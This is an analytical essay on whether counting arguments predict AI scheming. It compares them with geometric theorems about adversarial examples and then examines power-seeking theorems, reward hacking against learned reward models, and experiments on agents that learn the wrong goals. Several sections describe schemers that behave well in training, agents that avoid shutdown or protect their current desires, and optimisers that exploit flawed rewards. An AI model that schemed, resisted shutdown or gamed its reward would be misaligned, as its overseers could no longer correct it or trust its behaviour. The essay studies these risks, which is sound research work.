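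The hospital example is plausible for a classifier that learned from past medical plans, but it is less informative about a model that understands its own situation and makes its own plans. Adversarial examples also weaken the essay's claim that networks tend to produce outputs that change little when their inputs change. Trained image classifiers can change their answers completely after an alteration that no person would notice, so this tendency doesn't prevent abrupt changes in behaviour.

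## What the volume argument has that counting over goals lacks

The volume argument and the counting argument both infer a problem from the size of a set of bad possibilities. In the volume argument this set is small, since a good classifier gets only a small share of images wrong. The argument therefore needs a measure of distance, which the theorems use to show that even a small set of errors can lie close to almost every other input. The counting argument starts from a bad set that contains nearly all the goals that would score well in training, so it needs a reason to think that training picks goals roughly in proportion to their number.

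### The arguments side by side

None of the works discussed so far compares these arguments part by part. The table, the four explanations after it and the judgements about them are this reference's own analysis, except where the text names a source.

| Argument | What it counts | Measure | What fixes the measure | Distance | Every system or a typical one? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
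| Sphere theorem | Inputs a classifier gets wrong | Probability of meeting the input | The task, which spreads points evenly over the sphere | Euclidean, between inputs | Every classifier with a given error rate | Most inputs lie close to an error |
| Random-weight theorems | Networks that a small change to an input can fool | Normal distribution over weights | How engineers set starting weights | Euclidean, between inputs | A typical untrained network | Most random networks are fragile |
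| Functions that overfit | Functions that fit the training data | Equal weight for each function | Principle of indifference | None | A typical function that fits | Networks fail on new data (false) |
| Goals | Goals that score well in training | Equal weight for each goal, or none stated | Indifference or intuition | None | A typical system that scores well | Scheming is likely, or at least a serious possibility |
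| Weight volume | Weight settings that fit the training data | Volume, or the distribution of starting weights | A chosen range of weights, or how engineers set them | None | A typical setting that fits | Most settings that fit also generalise, given enough data |

The random-weight theorems look most like the counting argument. Daniely and Schacham write that we should expect adversarial examples unless we restrict the weights or the inputs. This argument moves from most networks to a particular network, just as the counting argument moves from most goals to the one a model ends up with. The step is sound for an untrained network, because engineers draw its weights from a distribution like the one in the theorem. Training then changes the weights, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay close enough to linear to have adversarial examples for the same reason.

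Counting weight settings also involves a choice of measure. *Scheming AIs* notes in a footnote that a real computer can store only finitely many settings of a network's weights, so a literal count is possible in principle. But the result would depend on the number format. In the usual 32-bit format, about half of the representable numbers lie between −1 and 1, so counting each setting once would favour small weights far more than measuring volume does.

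The better reason to take weight volume seriously is that it seems to approximate what training does. The physicist Ard Louis (2024) infers from this that the explanation for generalisation probably doesn't depend much on a network's size or on the training method. That supports using weight volume to predict accuracy on new data, but it provides little evidence about goals.

### A measure that comes from a real process

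On the two spheres, the task determines how often each kind of input turns up, so a classifier with a 1% error rate will get 1% of its inputs wrong. Nobody has to use the principle of indifference to decide how much each point counts.

Goals have no such measure. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), the post that applied Bertrand's paradox to AI, concludes that "random" means nothing without some knowledge of the sampling process. Belrose responded to talk of "lots of ways" to scheme by asking, "With respect to which measure though?" She would restate the phrase as the claim that scheming networks have high measure, which people could debate using evidence.

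One commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* uses a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses to illustrate the problem. Almost every possible value for the bias is wrong, but anyone who has seen the tosses can be confident that the bias is between about 0.57 and 0.63. The number of wrong values doesn't matter because the tosses make values in that range far more probable than the rest. The claim that most goals are bad still needs to hold under the measure training actually follows, even if, as another commenter argued, it holds under every measure that seems reasonable.

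The measure can come from a source other than the data. The random-weight theorems hold for any fixed input and take their measure from the way engineers set the weights. In these theorems and the sphere theorem, a known process generates the things being counted. The count of functions that overfit lacks such a process, and its conclusion is false. But the volume argument can fail even with a real measure. Photographs come from a real distribution, but that distribution doesn't seem to be concentrated at the distances that matter.

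In their sphere and cube theorems, Shafahi and colleagues measure a classifier's regions by volume, then multiply by the peak density of a class to get a limit on probability. The peak density accounts for the difference between volume and the class's actual distribution. An argument about goals would need a similar factor for how much more likely training is to produce a particular goal than the chosen measure implies.

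Nobody knows that factor, and it could be enormous. The illustrative guesses about friendly systems in the discussion of Bertrand's paradox imply a factor of at least 10^8,999. A factor that large makes a count useless, just as the high density of photographs makes the cube theorem useless for them.

### A claim about every classifier

The sphere theorem holds for every classifier with a given error rate, so its conclusion doesn't depend on which of these classifiers training produces. The counting argument allows that some systems that score well may not be schemers, so it needs a premise about which systems training favours.

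The theorem does depend on one result of training, the error rate. For the quadratic network on the spheres, a count over weights can be compared with what training did. Gilmer and colleagues observe that many settings of the network's coefficients give very low error rates, and that the freedom in choosing them grows with the dimension. Suppose each of the 500 coefficients were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 1.2. Only about one setting in 10^146 would have every coefficient in the permitted range, but nearly all the others would misclassify fewer than one point in 10^20.

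A counting argument would therefore lead us to expect a network that passes every random test but still has errors. Training on a fixed set of a million points produced such a network. Training on an unlimited supply of fresh points produced a perfect network, despite the odds of one in 10^146. The number of possible settings was the same in both cases, so the count can't explain the difference.

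Trained networks can be proved fragile without proving that every classifier is. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023), Frei, Vardi and colleagues studied two-layer ReLU networks on data that form well-separated clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres are all √d from the origin, where d is the number of dimensions, and they lie in sufficiently different directions. Some networks are robust on such data, and fooling them requires a change proportional to √d. But once gradient descent with very small steps fits the training data well enough, it converges to networks that a much smaller change can fool.

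The same theorem shows that these networks classify new inputs accurately. It covers fragility on new inputs, whereas the earlier theorem of Vardi and colleagues covered only the training examples. It also allows large training sets, but its conditions on the clusters are strict. With 3,072 dimensions, it allows at most nine clusters, even if their centres are exactly at right angles and each cluster has a radius of about 1 and lies 55 from the origin.

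Frei and colleagues show where training leads, so they don't need to count networks. The counting argument about goals has no result of that kind, and it makes no claim that covers every system.

A claim about every classifier isn't enough to explain why real networks are as vulnerable as they are to adversarial examples either. The limits estimated for photographs apply to every classifier with a given error rate, but they allow classifiers much more robust than any that have been trained.

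### An attacker who searches

On the spheres, an attack found errors that millions of random tests had missed. Without an attacker, those errors would hardly ever matter. The theorem only has to show that a misclassified point exists nearby, because an attacker can then find it.

Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem about tampering with training sets also relies on an attacker. It covers any bad property of the trained system, which could in principle include a bad goal. But if nobody tampers with the training examples, a rare property stays rare.

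Bad networks can also lie close to good ones without training ever reaching them. Goldstein and colleagues found the overfitted networks near an ordinary one only by rewarding failure. The existence of a nearby schemer would therefore be weak evidence that training will produce it.

An argument needs an attacker only if the bad set is small. The weight-volume argument involves no attacker, yet Madhow and Wang proved that, under certain conditions, most networks that fit the data generalise. Likewise, if training gave schemers nearly all the probability, the counting argument would succeed without anyone searching for them. So the counting argument's more basic problem is that it lacks a measure over goals.

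### A premise that measurements can refute

Mahloujifar and colleagues suggested in 2018 studying whether images are concentrated, and Mahloujifar helped do so the following year. Shafahi and colleagues write that nobody can know the exact properties of real image distributions. Even without that knowledge, one slow-growing error set is enough to refute concentration.

A claim about typical systems is harder to refute, because one honest model or one schemer wouldn't show whether most models that score well are honest or scheming.

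Counting functions does lead to a testable prediction that wider networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions and most of the additional ones do badly on new data. According to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, wider networks usually generalise better and never worse, provided that engineers adjust the starting weights and the learning rate to the width. This is good evidence against giving every function equal weight.

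Behaviour in training doesn't reveal which networks are schemers, so testing a count over goals would require another way to identify them, as well as a well-defined measure. Belrose points to a measure that researchers can already calculate, the distribution over functions that very wide networks have before training. Hubinger agreed that this is the right kind of measure for a counting argument, but said it is hard to connect such low-level properties to deception.

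Mathematical proofs, including the proof of the sphere theorem, don't need premises that anyone can measure. But measurement is necessary to explain real classifiers with the theorem, or to predict what real AI systems will do from a count of goals.

### How far the volume argument succeeded

The volume argument proves its conclusion, but only for spaces that satisfy its assumptions. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the question in their title, whether adversarial examples are inevitable, is ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and how people measure changes. The theorems prove that adversarial examples are unavoidable for some combinations of these, but they don't prove this for photographs at the sizes of change researchers normally allow.

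Its record as a prediction is mixed. Larger photographs are easier to attack, as it implies, but the 2014 explanation predicts the same.

Gilmer and colleagues also concluded from the spheres that classifiers can become significantly more robust only by making fewer errors. On handwritten digits, however, adversarial training produced a network that was more robust despite making more errors. They recognised that real data might not follow the pattern of the spheres.

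They also concluded that adversarial examples share no feature that distinguishes them from other errors, so a detector can't work by looking for one. This fits the poor record of detectors, but attackers had already beaten many detectors by the time the paper appeared.

The volume argument explains adversarial examples very well for the spheres, but it fails as the main explanation for photographs, where Zhang and Evans estimate that concentration accounts for only a small part of the accuracy lost to attacks.

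The bias of training is a better candidate explanation for adversarial examples, though the proofs cover only simple networks. Vardi and colleagues believe that adversarial examples in general result from this bias, which can make trained networks fragile even when robust ones exist. Daniely and Schacham consider the case where robust networks exist more interesting, because adversarial examples are puzzling only if people can do the same task without being fooled.

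### What fragile classifiers suggest about counting

Adversarial examples might still support the intuition behind counting arguments, even if concentration doesn't explain them. Training checks a network's behaviour on a limited set of inputs, and a network can pass those checks while behaving in many different ways on other inputs.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* answers a similar worry with an example about frogs. A frog that snaps at small black dots catches as many flies as one that aims at flies, as long as the dots around it are flies. Belrose and Pope argue that evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, without selecting between these aims, and that SGD has the same easy task. In their view, a system that behaves well in those situations is aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice.

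Adversarial examples are a good reason to doubt this. A classifier can correctly label nearly every image it is likely to meet and still mislabel one that is almost identical to an image it gets right. Similarly, a frog that snaps at dots catches flies until someone shows it dots that aren't flies. AI systems may also meet unfamiliar situations without an attacker, when people start using them for new tasks.

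Melamed and colleagues study a setting that partly justifies counting over weights. The training data leave some directions unused, and the weights for those directions keep their random starting values. That part of the trained network therefore probably has any property that most random draws have. Under the conditions of their theorem, the same small change in the unused directions can alter the network's answer on many different inputs. Real images come somewhat close to this setting. For handwritten digits, 153 of the 784 directions account for 95% of the variation, so the images vary little in the other 631.

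But random leftover weights make a network unreliable, which is very different from giving it a goal. A schemer has to act competently in an unfamiliar situation, and it would be surprising if weights that training never touched produced that competence.

The case against treating adversarial examples as support for counting is stronger. Many of them exploit patterns that networks learned from the data, so they aren't an arbitrary sample of all possible mistakes. In the theorem of Frei and colleagues, someone who knows the data distribution can compute a change that fools the trained network on new inputs, without seeing the network or the particular input. The training bias that causes this vulnerability also makes the network accurate on ordinary inputs, however wide the network is. A wider network has many more ways to fit the training data and fail elsewhere, but training doesn't produce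 them.

Researchers already knew about adversarial examples when they proved the geometric theorems. Once people know that bad cases occur, it is easy to find a space in which they are numerous. Someone who had counted functions before adversarial examples were discovered would have expected networks to fail on ordinary new images as well as altered ones, and would have been wrong about the ordinary ones.

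Adversarial examples are therefore good evidence that a network can succeed on familiar inputs and fail on unfamiliar ones, but much weaker evidence that its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs will be whichever kind is most numerous. In the cases researchers understand best, that behaviour depends on the data, the starting weights and the bias of the training method. Someone who expects scheming would need to explain why these factors favour it.

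## Whether a similar argument could be made about goals

The counting argument lacks a measure over goals, but an argument about goals might need only something weaker. The expansion theorems use a measure only over the inputs a system receives. Some theorems about rewards assume a symmetry between outcomes, and one needs no measure. All of these theorems can be applied to goals or to something close to them.

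### An optimiser in place of an attacker

Developers often train a model to produce outputs that score well according to a reward network, a second network that predicts how much people would approve of each output. The reward network makes mistakes. Because training searches for high scores, it can find outputs that the network wrongly scores highly, much as an attacker searches for inputs that a classifier mislabels.

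The proof for normally distributed inputs also works for plans, with a few substitutions. Suppose that n numbers describe each plan a system could produce, and that plans follow a standard normal distribution before any optimisation. Let t be the highest learned reward of any good plan, and let the overrated set E contain every plan that scores above t, so that all plans in E are bad. An optimiser starts from an ordinary plan and picks the highest-scoring plan within distance ε, so it ends up in E whenever E contains a plan within that distance.

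If E holds a share p of the probability, the Gaussian formula implies that E is within reach of 99% of starting plans when

ε = Φ⁻¹(1 − p) + 2.33.

For p = one in a million, ε is about 7.1. A typical plan described by 10,000 numbers has length 100, so an optimiser that can change a plan by about 7% of its length will almost always choose a bad one.

This argument needs a stronger premise than the one about classifiers, because it requires some bad plans to score higher than every good plan the optimiser can reach. An attacker can use any error, but an optimiser won't choose an overrated plan if a good one scores higher.

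Learned scores can have this flaw. When CLIP scores how well an image matches a phrase like "an image of a cat", real photographs typically get about 0.3 and white noise about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images with high scores and found noise-like ones that scored more than 0.6. They describe adversarial examples as a warm-up problem for alignment, and warn that getting AI systems to behave well on every possible image and text may be even harder.

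The assumption of a normal distribution is more doubtful. Nobody knows how an AI system's plans are distributed, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two plans. If plans, like photographs, are not normally distributed, a rare set of overrated plans could be far from most of the others.

An optimiser can find overrated plans without concentration. Suppose it draws plans at random and keeps the one with the highest score. If 1% of plans are overrated, 69 draws give it an even chance of including at least one, and 459 draws give it a 99% chance. Concentration matters more for very rare mistakes. If one plan in a billion is overrated, the optimiser needs about 700 million draws for an even chance, but if plans are normally distributed, a typical plan is at most about 6 units from an overrated one.

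Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised against an imperfect reward. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised the language model against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising. When the optimiser worked by drawing many outputs and keeping the best, the large model's score closely followed the curve

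d(α − βd).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised outputs and the original ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β.

Neither the theorem nor this experiment involves a hidden goal. A model that produces an overrated output is doing what training rewarded, and people can discover the problem by inspecting high-scoring outputs if they can recognise a bad one. A schemer behaves well in training, so its outputs there can deserve their high scores. The expansion argument is therefore a reason to worry about flawed rewards, but it doesn't show that training produces schemers.

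### Goals as points on a sphere

The geometry also applies directly to goals. Suppose a goal gives a value to each of n outcomes. Adding the same number to every value, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change which choices the goal favours. Every goal except complete indifference therefore corresponds to a point on a sphere of radius 1 in n − 1 dimensions.

If every point on this sphere is equally likely, almost all goals are nearly at right angles to the intended one, which means they are almost unrelated to what people want. With 10,000 outcomes, the correlation between a random goal and the intended goal is typically about 0.01, positive or negative. Very few random goals would be strongly opposed to what people want.

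However, concentration of measure also favours safe goals. If one goal in a million is safe, a typical goal is at most about 0.05 away from a safe one, by the same bound that puts a classifier's errors close to most inputs. A small correction would then be enough to make almost any goal safe.

This changes if safe goals are exponentially rare. Suppose a goal is safe only if its correlation with the intended one is at least 0.5. With 10,000 outcomes, fewer than one goal in 10⁶⁰⁰ is safe, and a typical goal is about 0.52 away from the nearest safe one. The geometry doesn't determine how closely a goal must match the intended one to be safe, and training doesn't pick points on this sphere at random.

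### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Power-seeking theorems don't try to predict an agent's goal. They show what most goals would lead it to do. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the idea with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three outcomes have the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order:

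| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

The best outcome is on the right in four of the six cases. The same is true for any three different values, so we don't have to decide how likely an agent is to have one set of values or another. We only have to assume that each value is equally likely to belong to any of the outcomes, which is a much weaker assumption than a complete measure over goals. More generally, if one choice leads to k possible outcomes and the other to m, the second choice is best in m/(k + m) of the cases.

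Turner, Smith and colleagues had already proved results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), for agents that move between a finite number of states and receive a reward in each. Under certain conditions, if the possibilities that follow one choice include a copy of those that follow another, at least as many permutations of any reward function favour the first choice as the second.

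"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as roughly the reward an optimal agent could obtain from that state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If every state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two dead ends has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such random rewards.

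In this model, an agent that is shut down can't move to any other state. If an agent cares only about its average reward over unlimited time and could settle in several other states, most permutations of its reward favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from switching them off if they could.

Turner and Tadepalli extended the argument to agents that don't choose optimally. They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its parameters, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose every parameter setting that leads to set A has n permuted versions that lead to set B, and no two settings for A share any of these versions. Then at least n times as many permuted settings lead to B as to A.

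A procedure isn't retargetable if it always makes the same choice, or if it learns too poorly to reach the other outcomes. For example, in the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a learning method called DQN never leaves the first room, whichever items the reward favours. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable and therefore tend to produce agents that seek power.

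### What the permutations leave open

Permuting values avoids one choice of measure, but someone still has to choose how to list the outcomes. If the Pac-Man example distinguished three ways of being killed by the ghost, going left would lead to three of the five outcomes and be best in 60% of cases.

Turner and Tadepalli give an example in which this choice reverses the prediction. Suppose the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible first actions and will die unless it chooses to climb down a ladder. If the reward depends on the action itself, a different action is best in four fifths of the permutations, so the player usually dies. If the reward depends on what is on the screen 1,000 steps later, climbing down is best in most permutations, because most of the possible screens can appear only if the player is still alive.

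Weighting the permutations equally is a further assumption. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. Suppose the ghost represents shutdown, and when designers want the agent to stop, they make shutdown the most valuable outcome 90% of the time. Only 10% of agents would then avoid it, instead of two thirds.

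These theorems still give some support to the counting argument's premise that many different long-range goals would give a model a reason to avoid being shut down or changed, but they don't show that training gives a model such a goal.

Turner later criticised this work. In 2024, he joked that he was an expert on irrelevant counting arguments because he had written two papers of them. He also regretted spending thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems, and blamed this on the mistaken idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that try to maximise reward. He has been less critical of the paper on retargetability, which he thinks could apply to realistic training.

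### What random desires predict

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent, Sia, would do if her desires were random. He gives each way the world could turn out an independent random value, and assumes that these values are spread symmetrically around the same average. In any single decision, Sia is then just as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse, whether the act is acquiring resources or learning to dance.

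With three or more acts, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. Averaging over several possible results pulls an act's expected value towards the middle, so the act is less likely to be the best. The effect can be small. Suppose one act has only one possible result, two others each have two equally likely results, and the values of all the results follow the same normal distribution. Sia chooses the first act about 37% of the time, compared with 33% if she had no bias.

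Gallow does find a bias towards having more choices later. Suppose Sia can take a prize today and end the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow, and so on for 100 days. In any pair of complete plans, each is equally likely to be the better one, but 99 of the 100 plans begin with waiting. If the prizes' values are independent and follow the same distribution, she waits on the first day 99% of the time. This result agrees with the power-seeking theorems.

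However, Gallow points out that more choices don't always mean more safety or power. In another example, Sia can choose certain survival, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. If her desires are random, she is much more likely to play, other things being equal, because playing can lead to further choices. Humans might also create more decisions for Sia to make, so a bias towards having more choices isn't necessarily a bias towards eliminating people.

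Gallow also finds that Sia would often protect her current desires. Suppose that keeping them lets her choose between two outcomes, while changing them leads to a third. If the values she assigns to all three outcomes follow the same distribution, she keeps her desires two thirds of the time, the same share as in the Pac-Man example. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

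In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to the idea that most goals favour power. He assumes that swapping the values an agent assigns to any two outcomes doesn't change how probable those values are, that no range of values is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. An option gives an agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one option allows everything another does and more, an agent with random values is more likely to choose the option that allows more. If that option expands the possibilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

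Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of every possible situation by power can predict what random agents tend to choose. Suppose an agent has two options and there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

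An agent that considers one outcome terrible and the other nine perfect prefers the first option, because it can avoid the terrible outcome completely, while the second option leaves a one in twelve chance of it. An agent that considers one outcome perfect and the other nine worthless prefers the second option, which gives it a 25% chance of the perfect outcome instead of 11%. Which option random agents tend to choose therefore depends on how common each type of agent is, and symmetry between outcomes doesn't determine that.

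The difficulty doesn't arise for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other option can have a higher expected value for any agent in Tarsney's model, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. His results are therefore more informative about a system that could realistically take control of the world than about one with rivals of similar strength. He doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be even approximately random.

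Even if power would help with most goals, an agent may not pursue it. Gallow notes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become one because he would rather use the time for other things. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) likewise argues that an agent usually has several goals and won't always sacrifice the others for one of them. Anyone who predicts catastrophe therefore has to show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would disempower humanity to gain power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also argues that the leading theorems don't establish that artificial agents are likely to seek power.

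### Proxy rewards that can be gamed

Skalse and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem that does not involve random goals. It concerns proxy rewards, which developers use in place of the reward they really want. They call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy (a way of behaving) to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. If every policy is available, any proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The only exceptions are trivial rewards that value all policies equally.

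The proof uses the fact that both rewards are weighted sums of how often a policy leads to each situation. Unless one sum equals a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, some small change in these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. The set of all policies is varied enough to include such a change.

A proxy reward can be hackable even if it ranks individual outcomes correctly. Suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and proxy rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. A policy that leads to the best outcome 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time averages 0.55 on both. Switching to a policy that always leads to the middle outcome raises the average proxy reward to 0.6 but lowers the average true reward to 0.5.

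Of the results about goals, this one is closest to the theorems that cover every classifier. If we treat a model's learned goal as the proxy, any learned goal that isn't equivalent to the intended one must conflict with it over some pair of policies. Almost all goals conflict with the intended one in this way, under any measure that spreads smoothly over the possible values.

But an imperfect goal can be harmless. In the example with three outcomes, an agent that maximises the proxy will always choose the outcome that also maximises the true reward. The theorem shows that a conflict exists somewhere, but not that it is large or that optimisation leads to it. An argument for scheming would have to show much more than that the AI's goal is imperfect.

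### The wrong goals that trained agents learn

Experiments suggest that wrong goals are far from arbitrary, at least in simple agents. Langosco and colleagues, who trained the agent that went right instead of looking for a coin, found similar mistakes in other games. One agent learned to find cheese in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. Another learned to go to a yellow line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it usually went to the gem.

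A third agent received a reward for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was nearly always useful. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

In each game, the learned goal was closely linked to the intended one during training. Such a link would have been extremely unlikely if training had picked at random from all the goals an agent could have. However, a wrong goal could score well in training only if pursuing it led to the reward, and the researchers had deliberately built in the links. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how often training produces other kinds of wrong goal.

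They provide even less evidence about schemers, because these agents were too simple to scheme. A wrong goal also isn't necessarily safe just because it is linked to the intended goal, since an agent that hoards keys can fail at the task it was built for.

Experiments like these could provide a measure over goals that comes from a real process, which the counting argument lacks. Researchers could train many agents that differ only in their random starting weights and record how often each goal appears. The resulting measure would apply only to the game and training method used.

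### What a weight-volume argument would need

Another way to obtain a measure is to start from the distribution of a network's starting weights, which engineers know. In some small experiments, networks drawn at random from those that fit the data gave much the same answers as trained ones. If the same were true of goals, the probability of scheming would be roughly

S / F,

where F is the share of starting weights that fit the training data, and S is the share that both fit the data and lead to scheming.

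More data helps less against scheming than it does with generalisation. Additional examples rule out inaccurate networks, but not schemers that answer correctly. Among networks that always answer correctly, the ratio of schemers to honest networks stays the same as in the starting distribution, however much ordinary data developers add.

That ratio could be extremely sensitive to small differences. Suppose, for illustration, that a network must have k extra weights within a particular tenth of their range to scheme, while an honest network needs m extra weights at the same precision to represent the intended goal. If everything else is equal, the ratio of schemers to honest networks is

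10^(m − k).

If m is larger than k by three, there are a thousand schemers for every honest network, and if k is larger by three, the ratio is reversed. Large language models have billions of weights, and nobody can estimate m or k that precisely. Carlsmith's doubts about the simplicity argument amount to a guess that k is larger.

An even more basic problem is that nobody can reliably tell which goal, if any, a given set of weights has. Researchers could instead define scheming by what a network does when bad behaviour would succeed. They wouldn't need to find a goal inside the network, but they would have to create such situations without the model recognising them as tests. They could also try to identify goals from the network's internal activity, but this assumes that the network represents goals in a form they can recognise.

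The distribution of random initial weights may also be the wrong measure for a modern language model. Developers first train the model to predict text and then to carry out tasks, so any goals it acquires in the second stage depend on what it learned in the first. The relevant measure would have to cover the models that the first stage produces, and it would be much harder to describe.

Researchers could still test the idea on a very small version of the coin game. They could draw random weights until they had many networks that always reached the coin when it was on the right, then move the coin and measure what share still went right. Comparing this share with the share among trained networks would show whether weight volume predicts which goal training produces, at least for agents too simple to scheme.
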